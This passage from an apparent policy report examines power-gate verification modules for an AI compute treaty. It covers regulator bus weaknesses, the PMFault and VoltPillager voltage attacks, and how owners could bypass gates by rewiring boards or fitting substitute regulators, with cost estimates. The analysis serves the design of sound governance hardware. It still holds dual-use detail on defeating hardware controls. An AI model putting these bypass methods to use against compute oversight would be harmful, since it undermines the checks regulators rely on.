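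Petrie and Aarne say that false alarms should be rare but do not give a rate. They guess that owners would accept a total cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations require it, and 20 percent with strong support from top leaders. In a regulated cluster of 100,000 accelerators, false cut-offs alone would use up the full 5 percent. To keep the loss at 1 percent, each gate could trip falsely only once in five million hours.

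Large training runs already stop often for other reasons. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Gates with the assumed failure rate would have added about 21 more, an increase of 5 percent. An operator would barely notice the difference, but nobody has built and tested a gate this reliable.

Putting several accelerators behind one gate reduces the number of gates that can fail:

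| Accelerators per gate | Average time between interruptions, 10,000 accelerators | Average time between interruptions, 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 | 200 hours | 20 hours |
| 8 | 800 hours | 80 hours |
| 72 | 7,200 hours | 720 hours |

This favors the rack feed, at least for jobs that stop when any accelerator stops. However, the operator would need a whole rack of spare capacity, because one faulty contactor would shut down 72 accelerators.

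Another remedy is to connect two switches in parallel, so that the board keeps its power if either one opens by mistake. If technicians replace a failed switch within a day, both would be open at the same time only about once in 20 billion hours. But an owner who wants to force the gate on would then have to defeat only one switch, so the parties would have to choose between reliability and security.

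Missed renewals can cut power to every accelerator at once. If the parties' signing computers broke down and 10,000 accelerators lost power for 10 hours, the operator would lose 100,000 accelerator-hours, as much as from 20 separate false trips. Renewing a seven-day lease daily would prevent most such losses, since the operator would have at least six days to fix the problem. The drawback is that the lease gives an owner who cheats an extra week of computing.

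### Who can refuse consent

Owners worry about reliability, but their deeper objection is that a rival government with a veto over renewals could threaten a shutdown to win concessions in a trade dispute, or carry one out at the start of a war.

The AI chip industry's best-known statement against such controls is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025). Nvidia argues that a built-in switch is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit, and that its GPUs also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It compares the idea to buying a car from a dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the government's access made people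 unwilling to trust the device.

Part of this argument does not apply to a treaty. Nvidia objects to permanent controls inside the chip that outsiders could use without the owner's knowledge. A verification module would be a separate device with a published design, and the owner's government would have agreed to it. Medical scanners are also unlikely to need clusters large enough for the draft treaty to cover. But the signing system would still be a single point of failure. Anyone who stole enough signing keys could license forbidden work, and anyone who disabled the system could eventually shut down every data center that depends on it. The comparison with the car dealer also understates an owner's worry, since a military rival would hold the remote control.

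The dispute has shaped a much weaker American measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some method of checking whether the chips have been smuggled to a forbidden destination. The method could be inspections, signed statements or signals that reveal a chip's approximate location. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in June for the House defense bill, states that nothing in the measure directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Under another clause, the measure cannot be read as requiring location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The requirements do not apply to chips in the United States.

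Supporters use the kill-switch clause to answer Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and that location checks would estimate a chip's position to within about 50 miles but could not disable it. The second claim is sound, but the first goes further than Huizenga's text. The clause prevents officials from treating the Act as an instruction to require kill switches. It does not prohibit them, and Congress could authorize them in another law, including one that implements a treaty.

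The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the bill in March. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), this was the last approval the bill's backers needed. The bill was not yet law on December 4, and its final wording could differ from Huizenga's version.

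Public claims about technical feasibility have been unreliable in this debate. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though he has nothing from them in writing. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on November 30 it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing to run its own monitoring software. Chip makers may therefore accept monitoring under enough political pressure, but a power gate would be a much larger concession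 because it can stop the chips.

Several protections that Petrie and colleagues designed against abuse of firmware updates could also apply to leases. One is to require signatures from k of n parties, so that any k can grant consent and any n − k + 1 can block it by refusing to sign. If three of five parties must sign, neither the United States nor China could license its own chips or shut down the other's by itself. Each would still have to worry about which side the other three favor. The method fails in a treaty with only two parties, because either each party can license its own chips or each can veto the other's licenses.

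Long leases also weaken a veto, because they give the owner time to negotiate or find another solution before the power goes off. With a 90-day lease, a hostile refusal would take up to three months to have any effect. That delay protects an honest owner, but it would also let a cheating owner go on training.

The third protection is a minimum set of rules that the parties approve permanently. An owner who rejects a new restriction, or whose rivals refuse to sign anything, could always go back to these rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest a limit on how many accelerators can work together in a cluster. Their security processor could enforce such a limit because it sits between the accelerator and the network. A power gate cannot detect which chips are connected, so its minimum would have to be a fixed number of accelerators that may always run.

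The number of accelerators with permanent consent would have to be small. If an owner with 10,000 H100s could always run 5 percent of them, those 500 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. Sixteen chips, the most that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would need about two years. Permanent consent for 16 accelerators would keep a few essential services running through a political dispute, but it would do little for a company whose business depends on the rest.

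## Regulators that obey any sender

A module that switches an accelerator's regulators over PMBus shares the bus with the owner's management controller. An ordinary regulator cannot distinguish between commands from the two, so if the module sends "off" and the owner then sends "on", the chip starts again.

### What travels on the bus

PMBus dates from 2005, and more than 40 companies have adopted it. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) describes how it works on a server board. One wire carries a clock signal and another carries data. To change a setting, a controller sends the regulator's seven-bit address, a command code and the new value, and the regulator acknowledges each byte. At 100,000 bits per second, the slow end of the bus's range, a short command takes about 0.3 milliseconds. Other commands return telemetry on the regulator's voltage, current and temperature.

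Commands can change almost everything about a regulator's behavior. Texas Instruments' datasheet *TPS544B27W 4V to 18V Input, 20A Buck Converter With PMBus® and Telemetry* (2025) describes a regulator for servers, hardware accelerators, and other uses. Its output can be set anywhere from 0.25 to 5.5 volts. Another setting determines what turns it on: the enable signal, an "on" command, both together, or input power alone. The factory setting uses only the enable signal, but a command can change that and save the new setting as the default.

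Even if the module controls the enable wire and never uses the bus, the owner can use an open bus to set the regulator to ignore the wire.

Nothing in an ordinary PMBus message identifies the sender. An optional checksum detects transmission errors, but any device on the bus can calculate a correct one. Replies don't identify their sender either, so if the module reads a regulator's current and receives "zero", the reply could have come from another device at the same address.

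The designers of PMBus accepted that regulators would obey any sender in order to keep the bus simple. According to the System Management Interface Forum's *PMBus® Specification Working Group Addressing Security Concerns* (2023), PMBus has always relied on the security of the controllers that send the commands. That is reasonable when the owner wants to keep outsiders away from a server, but under a treaty the owner is the adversary and already runs the management controller.

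A module could send its "off" command repeatedly. The bus is fast enough to carry the command a thousand times a second, and a chip that loses power several times a second does no useful work. The owner would then have to stop the module's commands from taking effect, and the regulator's own write protection might be enough to do this. Texas Instruments' regulator has a setting that blocks all further changes, whoever requests them, until the regulator loses power. If the owner applies this setting while the chip is running, the module's "off" command has no effect.

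Because all of this is done in software, an owner who had worked out the commands for one board could send them to 10,000 identical boards over the management network without opening any servers.

### PMFault

Chen and Oswald used software to attack the regulator on a common Supermicro server board with an Intel Xeon processor. They assumed an attacker with full control of the server's operating system but no physical access. The processor and the management controller could both reach the regulator. Commands sent directly from the processor made it stall, so they attacked through the management controller.

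The management controller accepted firmware that Supermicro had not signed, so an attacker could install a modified version. It also had a legitimate maintenance function that passed commands to the bus, and anyone with full control of the operating system could use this function without the controller's password.

The first attack lowered the voltage until the processor made arithmetic errors. It targeted Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an Intel feature that runs sensitive code in protected enclaves that even the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Intel had already blocked an earlier attack of this kind by disabling software control of voltage through the processor. PMFault bypassed that fix by sending commands to the regulator instead.

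With the processor running at 2 gigahertz, multiplication errors appeared at 0.845 volts. Chen and Oswald then lowered the voltage while an enclave was calculating an RSA signature, a common type of digital signature. A faulty RSA signature can reveal the secret key that produced it. Of 253 attempts over about nine hours, 194 produced errors and 66 revealed the key, roughly one every eight minutes.

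The second attack raised the voltage. The processor's specified maximum was 1.52 volts, but the regulator accepted a setting that supplied about 2.84 volts for around a millisecond. Two such pulses destroyed the processor within seconds. The researchers repeated the experiment on a second, identical Xeon with the same result, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

Chen and Oswald crashed two more Supermicro boards of the same generation by lowering their voltage remotely, but did not try to destroy the processors because the machines belonged to someone else. An ASRock board had a regulator from a different maker, and they did not know the commands for setting its voltage precisely, but they could still switch the regulator off. The administrator could not turn it back on over the network, so somebody had to disconnect the server's power and reconnect it.

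The ASRock result is the closest of these to what a module would do. It shows that an "off" command can survive remote attempts to reverse it, but an owner in the building can undo it just by cycling the power.

The board that Chen and Oswald examined from Supermicro's next generation resisted the attacks. Its management controller checked a signature on new firmware and filtered out commands to the regulator, and its processor had no connection to the regulator's bus. Supermicro's *Voltage Regulator Module (VRM) and Inter-Integrated Circuit (I²C) Overvolting/Undervolting* (2023) nevertheless lists that generation as affected, along with the older one and two other product lines. The advisory may cover models that lack some of these protections. Its remedy is signed firmware for the management controller. Once customers install this firmware, they cannot replace it with an unsigned version.

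This fix protects owners from intruders, but it would do much less for a treaty. A signature only shows that Supermicro approved the firmware, and approved firmware could still switch a regulator on when the owner asks. A state could also order a manufacturer under its control to sign different firmware. Supermicro invites customers who prefer to keep unsigned firmware to contact its support team.

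Chen and Oswald did not test accelerators. An accelerator's board may use regulators with stricter limits, and its makers may have learned from PMFault. The destructive result also comes from two samples of one processor. But the basic weakness is in PMBus, not the Xeon. An unprotected regulator will execute a well-formed command from any device that can reach it.

### An attacker with two wires

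Better firmware and filters don't help if the owner connects another device directly to the regulator's bus. While studying the Supermicro board, Chen and Oswald connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, to the bus and caused the same kind of errors in an RSA calculation. The regulator did not require a password or check which device sent the commands.

An earlier attack, VoltPillager, used the separate bus that carries an Intel processor's voltage requests directly to the regulator. In Chen and Oswald's summary, the attacker attaches two wires to this bus and imitates the processor's requests. VoltPillager worked despite Intel's fix for the earlier software attack, but according to the PMFault project's website, it requires opening the server and adding hardware.

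That requirement is reassuring for most cloud customers, but under a treaty it barely limits the owner, who has the server, the tools and plenty of time. Attaching two wires to each of 10,000 boards would add a real labor cost, though probably a small one compared with the price of the chips.

Voltage attacks also weaken any verification that happens inside the chip. Chen and Oswald cite an attack by Buhren and colleagues on AMD's security co-processor, a small processor that attests to the state of the rest of the chip. By disturbing its voltage, Buhren and colleagues loaded their own firmware and extracted its secret keys, which let them carry out further attacks without physical access. If an accelerator signs reports about its own workload, an owner who controls its regulators might do something similar, and the reports might not reveal the interference. SGX, for example, can send a remote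 party a signed statement about its state, but the statement does not cover the management controller's firmware or the other devices on the regulator's bus.

### A module that could destroy the chip

PMFault also gives the owner a reason to refuse a module. Whoever controls a module that can set voltages can probably destroy the accelerator. A treaty might deliberately provide for that after tampering, but it could also happen to an owner who has complied.

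A destructive voltage would do far more harm than a false cut-off or a hostile refusal to renew a lease. An owner who loses power for a week loses a week of computing, while one whose 10,000 H100s receive a destructive voltage loses about $310 million of hardware and might wait many months for replacements. The damage takes seconds, so there would be no time to negotiate. A rival could hide the necessary function in the module and use it at the start of a war.

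The Xeon in Chen and Oswald's experiment often kept running at a lowered voltage while it gave wrong answers. If an accelerator behaves the same way, a hostile module could lower its voltage to corrupt a calculation without shutting anything down. The module might also extract secrets from protected software, as PMFault did. An owner will therefore want proof that the module cannot adjust the voltage at all, not just a promise that it won't.

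The simplest way to provide that proof is to give the module only a switch. For example, the board could require two signals before the regulator starts, one from the owner's equipment and one from the module, so that either side could keep the chip off. The module would have no wire to the voltage settings, so the worst it could do is interrupt the work. The owner's inspector can check this by examining a few connections, which is much easier than checking all the software in a module that sends commands.

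A module that can send an "off" command over a shared bus can usually send the regulator other commands as well, unless something between them blocks those commands. Blocking them restricts only the module, so the owner's own connection to the regulator still needs attention.

### Closing the bus

A dedicated bus would prevent the owner's management controller from accessing the regulator. The newer Supermicro board takes a partial step by leaving the processor off the bus. The module could send the owner the temperature and current readings needed to run the server safely. The change may be awkward on existing boards. The board in the main PMFault experiments has jumpers (small removable connectors) that can disconnect the regulator from the bus, but at least two of the other boards do not.

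Plug-in cards also need checking. Chen and Oswald found that a jumper setting can connect a card in an expansion slot to the server's management bus, so altered firmware on a graphics card could in principle send commands to the main processor's regulator.

Another option is a filter. Chen and Oswald suggest a small microcontroller that monitors the bus and garbles any dangerous command before it is complete. This could protect the chip from a destructive voltage, but an owner could also build one that garbles the verification module's "off" command.

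Locking the regulator's settings would be more useful. Texas Instruments states that basic PMBus write protection is meant to prevent accidental changes, not malicious ones. Miller's *Using the Security Features Inside the TPS546x24S Family of Step-Down Converters* describes stronger locks on some of the company's regulators. These regulators ship unlocked, and a designer can then protect the settings with a passkey or lock them permanently so that nobody can change them over the bus. Miller, who chairs the PMBus working group, recommends the permanent lock for mass-produced systems that will not need changes.

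The passkey in this family has 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values, and the regulator allows three wrong guesses before it needs a restart. Trying every value would take about 22,000 restarts, or six hours at one restart a second, and an owner could work on thousands of regulators at once. The 2025 Texas Instruments regulator accepts passkeys of up to 32 bits, and trying every 32-bit value would take about 45 years at the same rate. But a passkey crosses the bus unencrypted whenever someone uses it, so an owner recording the traffic can copy it.

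For a power gate, a permanent lock seems the best of these options. The parties would set the regulator to follow only the enable signal, which the module would control, then fix the voltage limits and lock both settings. The bus would still carry telemetry, but no command sent over it could start or damage the chip. If a processor requests its own voltage over a separate bus, the limits have to apply there too. On the 2025 Texas Instruments regulator, that second bus allows settings up to 3.04 volts, well above what a modern accelerator's logic uses.

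Chen and Oswald likewise recommend a voltage limit built into the hardware, because an attacker may always find another way onto the bus. In the long run, they want protection inside the processor package, either by monitoring the incoming voltage there or by moving the regulator into the package.

Locks can also have faults. Texas Instruments (2024) lists several in two regulators with passkeys. One is that the standard write protection does not work on the secondary regulator when designers link two. The parties would have to test the locks on the exact regulators they use.

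### Regulators that check for a key

Authentication would let the regulator check that a command came from the module. The two would share a secret key. For each command, the module would compute a code from the command and the key, and send it with the command. The regulator would repeat the calculation and reject the command if the codes differed. As with a lease, each message would also need a fresh random number or a counter, so that the owner could not reuse an old "on" command.

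The PMBus working group began developing security features in 2021, before PMFault. In its 2023 response to the attack, the System Management Interface Forum announced that PMBus 1.5 would let designers authenticate regulators, restrict which commands can change settings and optionally authenticate the commands themselves. Publication has been slow or at least confusing, since PMBus' *Current Specifications* lists 1.4 as the current published revision while manufacturers already advertise regulators with 1.5. The PMBus website also lists a profile for secure devices, dated July 2, 2026.

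Engineers use "authentication" for two checks. In attestation, the regulator proves to a controller that it is genuine and has the expected firmware or settings. In command authentication, the controller proves to the regulator that it is authorized to send commands. Attestation would help a module detect a substitute regulator, but only command authentication would stop the owner from overriding the module.

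Much of the progress in server power supplies has been in attestation. Quinn and Swenson (2026), in *APEC 2027 Industry Session Proposal*, outline four talks for a power-electronics conference, including one on an Open Compute Project standard for server power supplies that requires signed firmware and attestation while the supply is running. Microchip's *OCP Power Supply* demonstrates this kind of attestation, with a management controller requesting proof of a power supply's identity and a report on its firmware. These supplies are upstream of the accelerator's board and power much more than one chip.

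In another talk in the proposal, about the final regulators, Robert Santucci of Intel describes new PMBus commands for attestation, secure firmware updates and access control. They include a way to restrict certain commands to particular controllers on the bus, which is close to what a module needs.

A few regulators with cryptographic keys exist, at least as samples. Texas Instruments' *Security Features* (2021, revised 2024) lists two that use a 32-byte key for attestation and authenticated updates. The datasheet for one of them, *TPS544C27 4V to 18V Input, 35A, Buck Converter With SVID and PMBus®*, still marked it as preproduction in February 2026. Another of the company's regulators, from December 2025, is in full production, but its commands include a passkey and no cryptographic authentication.

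| Texas Instruments regulator | Protection of settings | Rated current | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPS544B27W | Passkey of up to 32 bits | 20 A | In production, December 2025 |
| TPS546C25 and TPS546E25 | 16-bit passkey | 35 A and 50 A | Listed, October 2024 |
| TPS544C27 | 32-byte key | 35 A | Preproduction, February 2026 |
| TPS544E27 | 32-byte key | 40 A | Listed, October 2024 |

A regulator with "authenticated updates" may also require a code only for changes to its stored settings, and still accept an "on" command from any sender. The parties would have to confirm that the protection covers the on/off command, or lock that command and use the enable wire instead.

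The regulator and the module need the same key, so somebody has to be trusted to install it. A manufacturer that keeps a copy could give it to the owner. The parties could install the keys together, using a different key for each board so that one stolen key would release only one accelerator.

The regulators with keys are also small. A 700-watt accelerator needs about 875 amperes, more than 20 times what the larger of the two can deliver, so neither could supply the main logic, but either could supply a minor rail. In the Open Compute start-up sequence, the carrier board releases the chip from reset only after every rail is ready, so a module that controlled one small regulator might keep the whole chip from starting. But a rail that needs only a few amperes is also the easiest for an owner to power from another source.

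## Rewiring the board around the gate

A regulator with permanently locked settings ignores every "on" command on the bus and responds only to its enable signal, so the owner's next target is the wire that carries that signal.

### A voltage has no sender

A regulator runs when the voltage on its enable input is above a threshold and stops when it is below. A module that grants consent might hold the input at 3.3 volts, but any other source of 3.3 volts has the same effect.

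A steady voltage can't carry an authentication code, so the regulator can't check where the signal came from. Engineers use such a simple signal because it is cheap and fast and works before any software has started.

A switch in the supply has a similar weakness. On a Vera Rubin compute board, the switch would sit between the 50-volt input and the board's converters. If the owner can reach both sides of the switch, they can wire around it, and the converters will work the same whether the switch is open or closed.

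Making the gate fail-off doesn't solve this, because the owner can supply a substitute signal so that the signal is never missing. A gate that passes both the absence test and the refusal test on an unaltered board can therefore fail both after the owner rewires the board.

In general terms, an owner could:

- supply the voltage that the module is withholding
- give the current a path around the switch
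- power the chip's side of the switch from a separate source
- change the part of the circuit that keeps the chip off when no signal arrives
- leave the gate in place and falsify what the module measures

Replacing the regulator, or moving the chip to a new board, would avoid the gate altogether but takes more work.

The current that a bypass has to carry is not much of an obstacle. An enable signal needs almost none. A path around a Vera Rubin board's input switch would carry about 96 amperes, and one around a rack's contactor about 265 amperes in each conductor, both of which ordinary heavy cable can handle. The number of gates matters more:

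| Position of the gate | Accelerators behind each gate | Alterations needed for 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Enable signal of one accelerator | 1 | 10,000 |
| Input of a Vera Rubin compute board | 2 | 5,000 |
| Supply to an Open Compute carrier board | 8 | 1,250 |
| Feed to a Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 139 |

If a pair of electricians could bypass two rack contactors a day, ten pairs could bypass all 139 in a week. Gating whole racks reduces false cut-offs, but it leaves the owner fewer gates to bypass.

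### Studying one board and altering thousands

For a large number of identical boards, the cost of a bypass has two parts:

total cost = cost of working out the bypass + number of boards × cost of altering one

Suppose 50 engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, need six months to work out a bypass. That would cost $5 million, far more than the price of a single accelerator. Spread over 10,000 H100s, it comes to $500 each, less than 2 percent of the price of an H100.

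The owner can also work out the bypass early, by studying a few boards in secret while it is still complying, and alter the rest only after it breaks the agreement. A countermeasure that makes the bypass harder to work out may therefore give the other parties no extra time to respond. A countermeasure slows a prepared owner only if it makes each board take longer to alter.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends layering several defenses, so that an adversary is less likely to get past all of them. It also warns that the attackers may be the chips' own users, who could have large economic or military gains at stake. Layers work best against an intruder who gets only one try, but an owner can practice on spare boards, defeat one layer at a time and start again after a mistake. Extra layers still make the owner's attack more work, but they reduce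 its chance of success much less than they would an intruder's.

### Countermeasures on the board

A circuit board is a stack of copper layers separated by insulation. A designer can run the enable wire through an inner layer, between sheets of solid copper, and choose a regulator with contacts underneath its package. An owner would have to X-ray a board or take a few apart to find the wire. Technicians would then have to reach it without breaking anything nearby, which takes longer than working on the surface and would ruin some boards.

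But every copy of the board has the wire in the same place, so the owner has to find it only once. The manufacturer could vary the layout, but each version would need its own design and testing. With 20 versions, the owner would have to search 20 times, still far fewer than 10,000.

A stronger defense would replace the enable voltage with authenticated messages. The regulator's controller chip would need a fresh code from the module every second or so, and would shut off the regulator's phases if a code was missing or wrong. But on most existing boards, technicians would have to replace the controller.

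After checking a code, the controller still has to switch the transistors in each phase on and off, and the pulses it sends to do this don't identify their source either. They are much harder to imitate than an enable signal, though. For a 700-watt chip, the owner would have to drive about 18 phases in turn, hold the voltage within 5 to 10 percent and respond to sudden changes in demand, which in practice means building a substitute controller. Designing one could take serious engineering, but the owner would do it only once and then fit the same part to every board.

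Giving each board its own key would not help here, because a substitute controller doesn't need one.

Another option is to put separate gates on several of the chip's power rails, such as those for its main logic, memory and links. The chip needs all of these rails, so the owner has to defeat every gate, and the work per board grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates. Each gate needs its own wire to the module, because a shared wire would let the owner defeat all the gates at once.

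More alterations also mean more accidents. If each one has a 2 percent chance of ruining the board, then:

share of boards that survive four alterations = 0.98⁴ = 92 percent

An owner with 10,000 H100s would lose about 780 boards, worth $24 million including their chips. Ten gates would raise the loss to about 1,830 boards, worth $57 million. These are probably overestimates, because a chip can survive the loss of its board and technicians improve with practice.

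The extra gates would also interrupt honest owners' jobs more often. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a job on 10,000 accelerators would be interrupted every 25 hours on average with four gates per accelerator, compared with every 100 hours with one.

A gate can also measure the current that passes through it. If the owner adds a second path while the chip has consent, some of the current will bypass the gate and the reading will be too low for the chip's workload. The module could check for this more directly by briefly opening its switch. If a 1,000-watt assembly has 1 millifarad of capacitors at its 54-volt input, the input voltage should fall by about 0.9 volts in 50 microseconds, which is too little to disturb the chip. If the voltage doesn't fall, another source is supplying the board.

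These checks are much less useful after consent ends. The switch is open, so the current through it should be zero. If the owner then adds a second path, the reading stays at zero while the chip runs at full power. The module could check for voltage on the chip's side of the switch, but the owner can falsify that measurement as well.

Even if the module detects the bypass, it cannot use the gate to stop it, because the gate's switch is already open. The module could alert the other parties, but that would not stop an owner who is cheating openly.

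An owner who wanted to hide a bypass while the chip still had permission to run would need a circuit that gives the module believable readings. Designing this circuit might take months because the readings would have to follow the chip's changing workload. The owner could then copy it cheaply for every identical board.

### Technicians who already work on these boards

Altering thousands of boards takes technicians who can modify them without ruining them. China already has a market for that skill, because the United States has banned sales of the A100 and H100 there since 2022 and Nvidia cannot legally repair the ones that arrived anyway. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters report from July 2025, describes about a dozen small companies that repair these chips. That estimate comes from two of the companies, both in Shenzhen.

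One company had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began working on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 a month, and it had a room with space for 256 servers where it could test them under data-center conditions. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. The other company had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10 percent of a GPU's original price.

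The repair companies' growth suggests that using restricted products without approved support is feasible, although an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters it was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

Some of their work is much easier than rewiring a board, such as running software tests, repairing fans, and finding faults in boards and memory. Ekoi's *Datacenter GPU Repair*, a service in Japan, advertises more relevant skills. It says it fixes regulator faults on H100 and H200 boards and uses a microscope to repair severed traces, the thin copper wires in a circuit board.

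Chinese workshops also make larger changes. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) reports that independent repair shops salvage chips from dead boards and modify GPUs by hand to give them more memory than Nvidia's official versions. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) reports that by October 2026, factories were moving chips from gaming cards to new server boards on a mass scale. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* describes robotic arms and automated soldering equipment doing part of that work, so an owner with a standard bypass might not need a skilled person for every step.

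### What altering 10,000 accelerators might cost

As a rough estimate from the Shenzhen figures, twelve companies would finish 10,000 accelerators in a little over four months if each handled 200 a month, or a little under two months if each handled 500. At the first company's repair prices, the work would cost $14 million to $28 million in total.

A bypass might go faster than a repair, because it would be the same on every board, while a repair starts with an unknown fault. But reaching a buried wire is harder than replacing a fan. The monthly rates are also the most that two companies said they could handle, and the other ten may be smaller. A state, however, could use far more people than a dozen small companies employ. With ten times their capacity, the same work would take 5 to 13 days.

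The cost is small compared with the value of most accelerators. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* puts the H100's black-market price in China at $45,000 to $53,000, well above the roughly $31,000 used earlier. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs cost about $400,000 in the United States and more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) on China's black market.

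| Accelerators | Value of 10,000 | $14 million as a share | $28 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2025 price used earlier | $310 million | 4.5% | 9% |
| H100, Chinese black market, 2025 | $450–530 million | About 3% | 5–6% |
| B300 with its share of a server, United States, 2026 | $500 million | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| B300 with its share of a server, Chinese black market, 2026 | $1.4 billion | 1% | 2% |

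The B300 rows assume that altering a newer board costs no more than repairing an H100 or A100, but it may cost the owner more. A bypass is less attractive on older chips because the alteration costs more relative to the chip's value. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports prices of up to $82,000 for a server of A100s. If such a server holds eight chips, each is worth about $10,000, and an alteration at repair prices would add 14 to 27 percent to that.

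The owner would not have to wait until the last board was ready. At the rate used earlier, reaching the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 H100-days, meaning one H100 running for 11,700 days or any equivalent combination. If technicians convert the same number of chips each day and every chip starts work at once, then:

H100-days completed = chips converted per day × (days since the start)² ÷ 2

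If twelve companies each converted 200 chips a month, they would add about 80 a day, and the owner would reach the limit after 17 days. At 500 a month each, they would add 200 a day, and the owner would reach it after 11 days. A real training run would take somewhat longer, because it is hard to use a steadily growing number of chips efficiently.

Because the number of days is squared, slowing the technicians delays the owner less than proportionally. If countermeasures made each alteration take ten times as long, the same workforce would reach the limit in 34 to 54 days, about three times as long as before. If the cost also rose tenfold, altering all 10,000 H100s would cost $140 million to $280 million, or 45 to 90 percent of their value at the 2025 price. That might deter a company, but a state that had already decided to break the treaty could pay it and hire more technicians to shorten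 the delay.

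## Replacement regulators and replacement boards

Buried wires and extra gates slow down an owner who tries to rewire a board, but the owner can instead leave the gate in place, still blocking power, and power the chip another way. The replacement could be a new server power supply, a different carrier board, a second final regulator or a whole new board for the chip. Hobbyists and small factories have already made most of these substitutions, though rarely with the newest accelerators.

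### What a substitute has to provide

The closer to the chip the owner takes over, the more the substitute has to do. For a 700-watt accelerator:

| What the owner replaces | What the substitute has to supply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Supply to the accelerator assembly | About 13 A at 54 V | Very little |
| Carrier board | The same, plus a small 3.3 V supply, start-up signals, clocks and data connections | Fast links to other chips |
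| Final regulator | About 875 A at 0.8 V | Distance, and sudden changes in load |
| The chip's whole board | Every rail, signal and data link | Designing the board and soldering the chip to it |

The supply to the assembly needs some spare capacity, but it doesn't have to be exact. According to Intel's design guide for PC power supplies, revision 5.0 of the standard for plug-in cards allows short peaks above a card's rated power. The accelerator may not start at all if the supply is too small. When a customer's new H200 cards failed to appear in a server, Supermicro blamed power cables that supported only 450 watts, because each card needs 600.

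Replacing the final regulator is much harder. Like the original, the substitute has to sit within centimeters of the chip and respond to sudden jumps in current, though it can use the capacitors already on the board.

The owner also has to reproduce the start-up sequence, but can imitate each of its signals. A server's management controller may report a fault when the original regulators stop responding, but the owner controls its software.

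### Regulator boards for overclockers

Overclockers, hobbyists who run chips far above their rated speed, have been able to buy external regulators for more than a decade. EVGA, a company known for its graphics cards, built the first of its EPOWER boards around 2010. bit-tech's *EVGA launches EPower VRM board* (2012) describes an early retail version that cost $99.99 and delivered up to 400 amperes. The EPOWER V of 2017 cost $250. It takes 12 volts from an ordinary PC power supply and delivers up to 600 amperes at 0.6 to 2.0 volts through 12 phases. A second output provides about 80 amperes for a card's memory.

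The user solders the EPOWER directly to a graphics card, where it replaces the main regulator. The connection has to be short and wide because at 600 amperes, even 0.1 milliohm of resistance lowers the voltage by 0.06 volts, or 7.5 percent of a 0.8-volt supply. The EPOWER can measure the voltage at the card and raise its output to offset a steady loss, but it reacts too slowly to correct for a sudden jump in current.

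The EPOWER's controller tests itself and then switches on its outputs, without coordinating with the controller on the card. The GPU stays in reset until it receives a power-good signal, which the user has to arrange separately, and then starts normally. A graphics card will therefore run on a regulator that its maker never approved, as long as the voltages and a few simple signals are right.

At 0.8 volts, 600 amperes is 480 watts. Based on current alone, an H100 would need two such boards, a 1,200-watt B200 would need three, and a Rubin GPU would need five. Two boards would cost $500, about 1.6 percent of the price of an H100. The boards would not fit in a server, because the accelerators sit close together under large heat sinks or cold plates. A state would have to design a smaller regulator for each type of assembly, which is ordinary work for power engineers but would take months.

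Overclocking is also an easier test than training. A training run lasts weeks, while an overclocker may need a card to survive only a few benchmark runs under liquid nitrogen and can accept destroying it. EVGA also designed these boards for consumer hardware, whereas an accelerator has memory stacked inside its package and usually more rails to supply. EVGA sold only a few hundred of some earlier versions, so the EPOWER is evidence that the method works but not that anyone can apply it to 10,000 chips.

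An owner would rarely choose to replace the regulator with an external one. If the module controls an enable wire or a switch at the board's input, imitating the signal or bypassing the switch is far cheaper. Replacement becomes worthwhile when the gate is inside the final regulator, for example when the regulator's controller requires authenticated messages that a substitute would not need.

### Data-center chips in desktop computers

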